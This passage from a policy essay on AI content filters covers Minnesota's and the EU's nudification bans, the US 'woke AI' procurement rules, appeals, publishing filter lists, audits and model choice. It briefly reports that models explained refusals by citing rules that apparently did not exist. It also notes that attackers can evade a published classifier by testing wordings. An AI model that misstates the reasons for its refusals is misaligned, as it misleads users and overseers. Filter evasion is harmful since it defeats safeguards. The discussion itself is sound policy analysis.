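xAI sued, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) considers the problem real but the law badly written. The ban applies even if the person in the picture agreed, and its definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh. A woman who asked Grok to show her in a bikini instead of a sundress would put xAI in breach of the law. xAI's own filing adds that the law has no exceptions for medical, artistic or political images. Minnesota already had a good model, because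 its supreme court had upheld a law against sharing intimate pictures without consent in 2020, partly because that law required intent and contained exemptions.

The state's lawyers, citing Moody, reply that because xAI is challenging the whole law before anyone has enforced it, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional uses outweigh its constitutional ones. In September, a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, finding that xAI had not shown it would suffer harm while the case continued. An appeals court then suspended the ban on 2 October, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota’s AI ‘nudification’ law for now* (2026). The order was a single sentence without reasons, so we can't tell from it how the court will eventually rule.

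The EU's ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, is narrower in the respect that matters most, because it concerns sexual or intimate content made without consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the agreement behind the ban covers systems made to produce such content, systems sold without reasonable safeguards against it, and anyone who uses AI systems to make it. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, said the apps mostly affect women and serve to humiliate them.

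Both bans have a legitimate aim under Article 19(3), protecting other people's rights. Minnesota's does worse on necessity because a law that banned only non-consensual images would restrict less and still protect the victims. The EU ban's weak point is legality, because developers have to work out which safety measures are "reasonable", and cautious developers may block harmless swimwear pictures too. Even a law limited to non-consensual images will cause some false positives, because an image filter can't detect whether the person in a photo consented.

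### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles: "truth-seeking", which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. The White House budget office (OMB) issued the implementing rules that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). New contracts must contain the principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. An agency can end a contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, and the rules expire after two years unless OMB extends them.

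The case for the order is that a government may decide what it buys. An official who uses a chatbot to summarise evidence needs accurate answers, and a supplier shouldn't be able to insert its own politics into them. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the order claims that principles of diversity, equity and inclusion lead to the suppression or distortion of facts.

The implementing rules are also milder than the order's title, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", suggests. A developer may build in a partisan judgement if the user asked for it or can readily see it. Agencies must request documents such as the usage policy and a description of the model, but should generally avoid demanding sensitive technical data. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) describes the text as closer to the government's usual approach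 to high-risk contracts.

The objection is that the order itself puts pressure on speech. It condemns one set of ideas by name while demanding neutrality, and Axios notes that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said the order was mainly aimed at diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers usually sell much the same model to everyone, so changing the answers for all users may be cheaper than making a federal version. Ordinary users would then get answers shaped by a government contract without knowing it.

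US law partly supports both sides. Under Moody, a state can't force a private platform to balance its views, but the order applies only to products the government pays for. In 2013, though, the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't make groups adopt its position on prostitution as their own in return for money to fight AIDS. A developer could rely on that ruling if an agency tried to control what the developer's model tells the public, but would have a weaker case if the agency only rejected a version meant for agency staff.

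The principle of neutrality would fail the test of legality if a government imposed it on everyone, because nobody can tell in advance which answer about affirmative action an official will consider neutral. It is a contract term, however, and its effect depends on enforcement. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticises the rules for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Weak enforcement makes direct pressure less likely, but a supplier that can't tell what counts as a violation may still act cautiously.

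### Notice and appeal

The simplest remedy is to tell users when a filter has stopped an answer, so they can rephrase the question, complain or try another model. The company should base the notice on its own records, not the model's explanation, because the Oversight Board found models citing explicit rules that apparently didn't exist. Notices work only for live filters, because a model can't report that an answer is missing a fact it never learned. For training filters, the most a developer can do is describe the filtered subjects when it releases the model.

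An appeal can correct a mistake that affects many people. In December 2008, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that maintains a blacklist of child abuse images, added a Wikipedia article to its list because the article showed the cover of a 1976 rock album. Customers of most large internet providers could no longer read the article, and the filter unintentionally stopped many of them from editing Wikipedia at all. The foundation reviewed the case under its appeals procedure and removed the entry after four days, citing the image's age and wide availability.

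Wikipedia noticed the block quickly because it is one of the largest sites on the web and has thousands of volunteers. The owner of a small blog wrongly removed from a training corpus may never find out. A company with millions of users also cannot review every refused question by hand. Appeals are therefore most useful for lasting blacklist entries, such as a blocked name or website, and for users whose work repeatedly triggers a filter.

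### Whether to publish the lists

Publishing a list lets outsiders find its mistakes. Researchers could not have shown which writing the C4 list removed if the list had been secret. The usual objection is that publishing a safety list helps the people it is meant to stop, because attackers who know which words an input filter looks for can avoid them. Publishing a classifier is riskier still, because an attacker can try thousands of wordings on a private copy until one gets through.

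This reply is convincing for live filters against dangerous requests. It is weaker for training filters, since an attacker who reads the list can't put the deleted documents back into a finished model. The attacker could use the list to write harmful pages that would pass the filter in the next crawl, but that is a slow and uncertain way to influence a model. Publishing a list of obscenities or political terms is even less risky, and users have more reason to want to see it. A list may not stay secret anyway, as happened when Copilot's was decoded.

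Publishing some lists would do harm. A public blacklist of child abuse sites would help people find them, and a public list of blocked names would draw attention to the people it protects. A company can instead publish the categories, the number of entries and the measured error rates, and show the entries only to an auditor.

### Audits and the EU's training-data summary

An outside auditor can test a secret filter if the company gives access to it. The auditor can measure how much harmless text the filter removes from different dialects, and check whether a model treats the same request differently when only the country changes. The US procurement rules let an agency ask a supplier which types of output its filters restrict, and whether it changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules. But the answers go to the agency, so the public may never see them.

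The EU requires some public disclosure. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, following a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The template asks for:

- the types of data and their approximate size
- the names of large public datasets
- whether the developer licensed private data, or used its customers' data or text generated by AI
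- the crawlers it used, when they ran and what kinds of sites they copied
- the top 10 percent of crawled domains by amount of content, or for small companies the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer
- general descriptions of how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The Commission began enforcing the AI Act in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The summary of training data describes what a developer included better than what it excluded. An auditor could use its list of domains to check whether major news sites are missing, but not to find a small community site that a filter removed. Developers don't have to publish their keyword lists, thresholds or error rates, and the summary's section on filtering concerns illegal content. A developer could therefore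 remove lawful slang or political opinion without disclosing it.

### A choice of models

Users who dislike one company's filters can sometimes switch to another company's model. Chinese models differ greatly in how readily they write posts critical of China, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without live filters. Letting users choose works well for questions of taste and politics, where reasonable people want different limits, and it means that neither the government nor a single company has to decide for everyone.

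Letting users choose between models with different filters can't work for weapons, since the people a filter is meant to stop would pick the model without it. Access for verified experts is a better solution there, though it excludes people who can't prove their profession. Users also need some information about how the models differ, so notices and audits are still necessary. Choice does little about gaps that the models share. Many developers start from Common Crawl and remove similar material, so someone whose dialect is nearly absent from one model's training data may find it just as scarce in another's.
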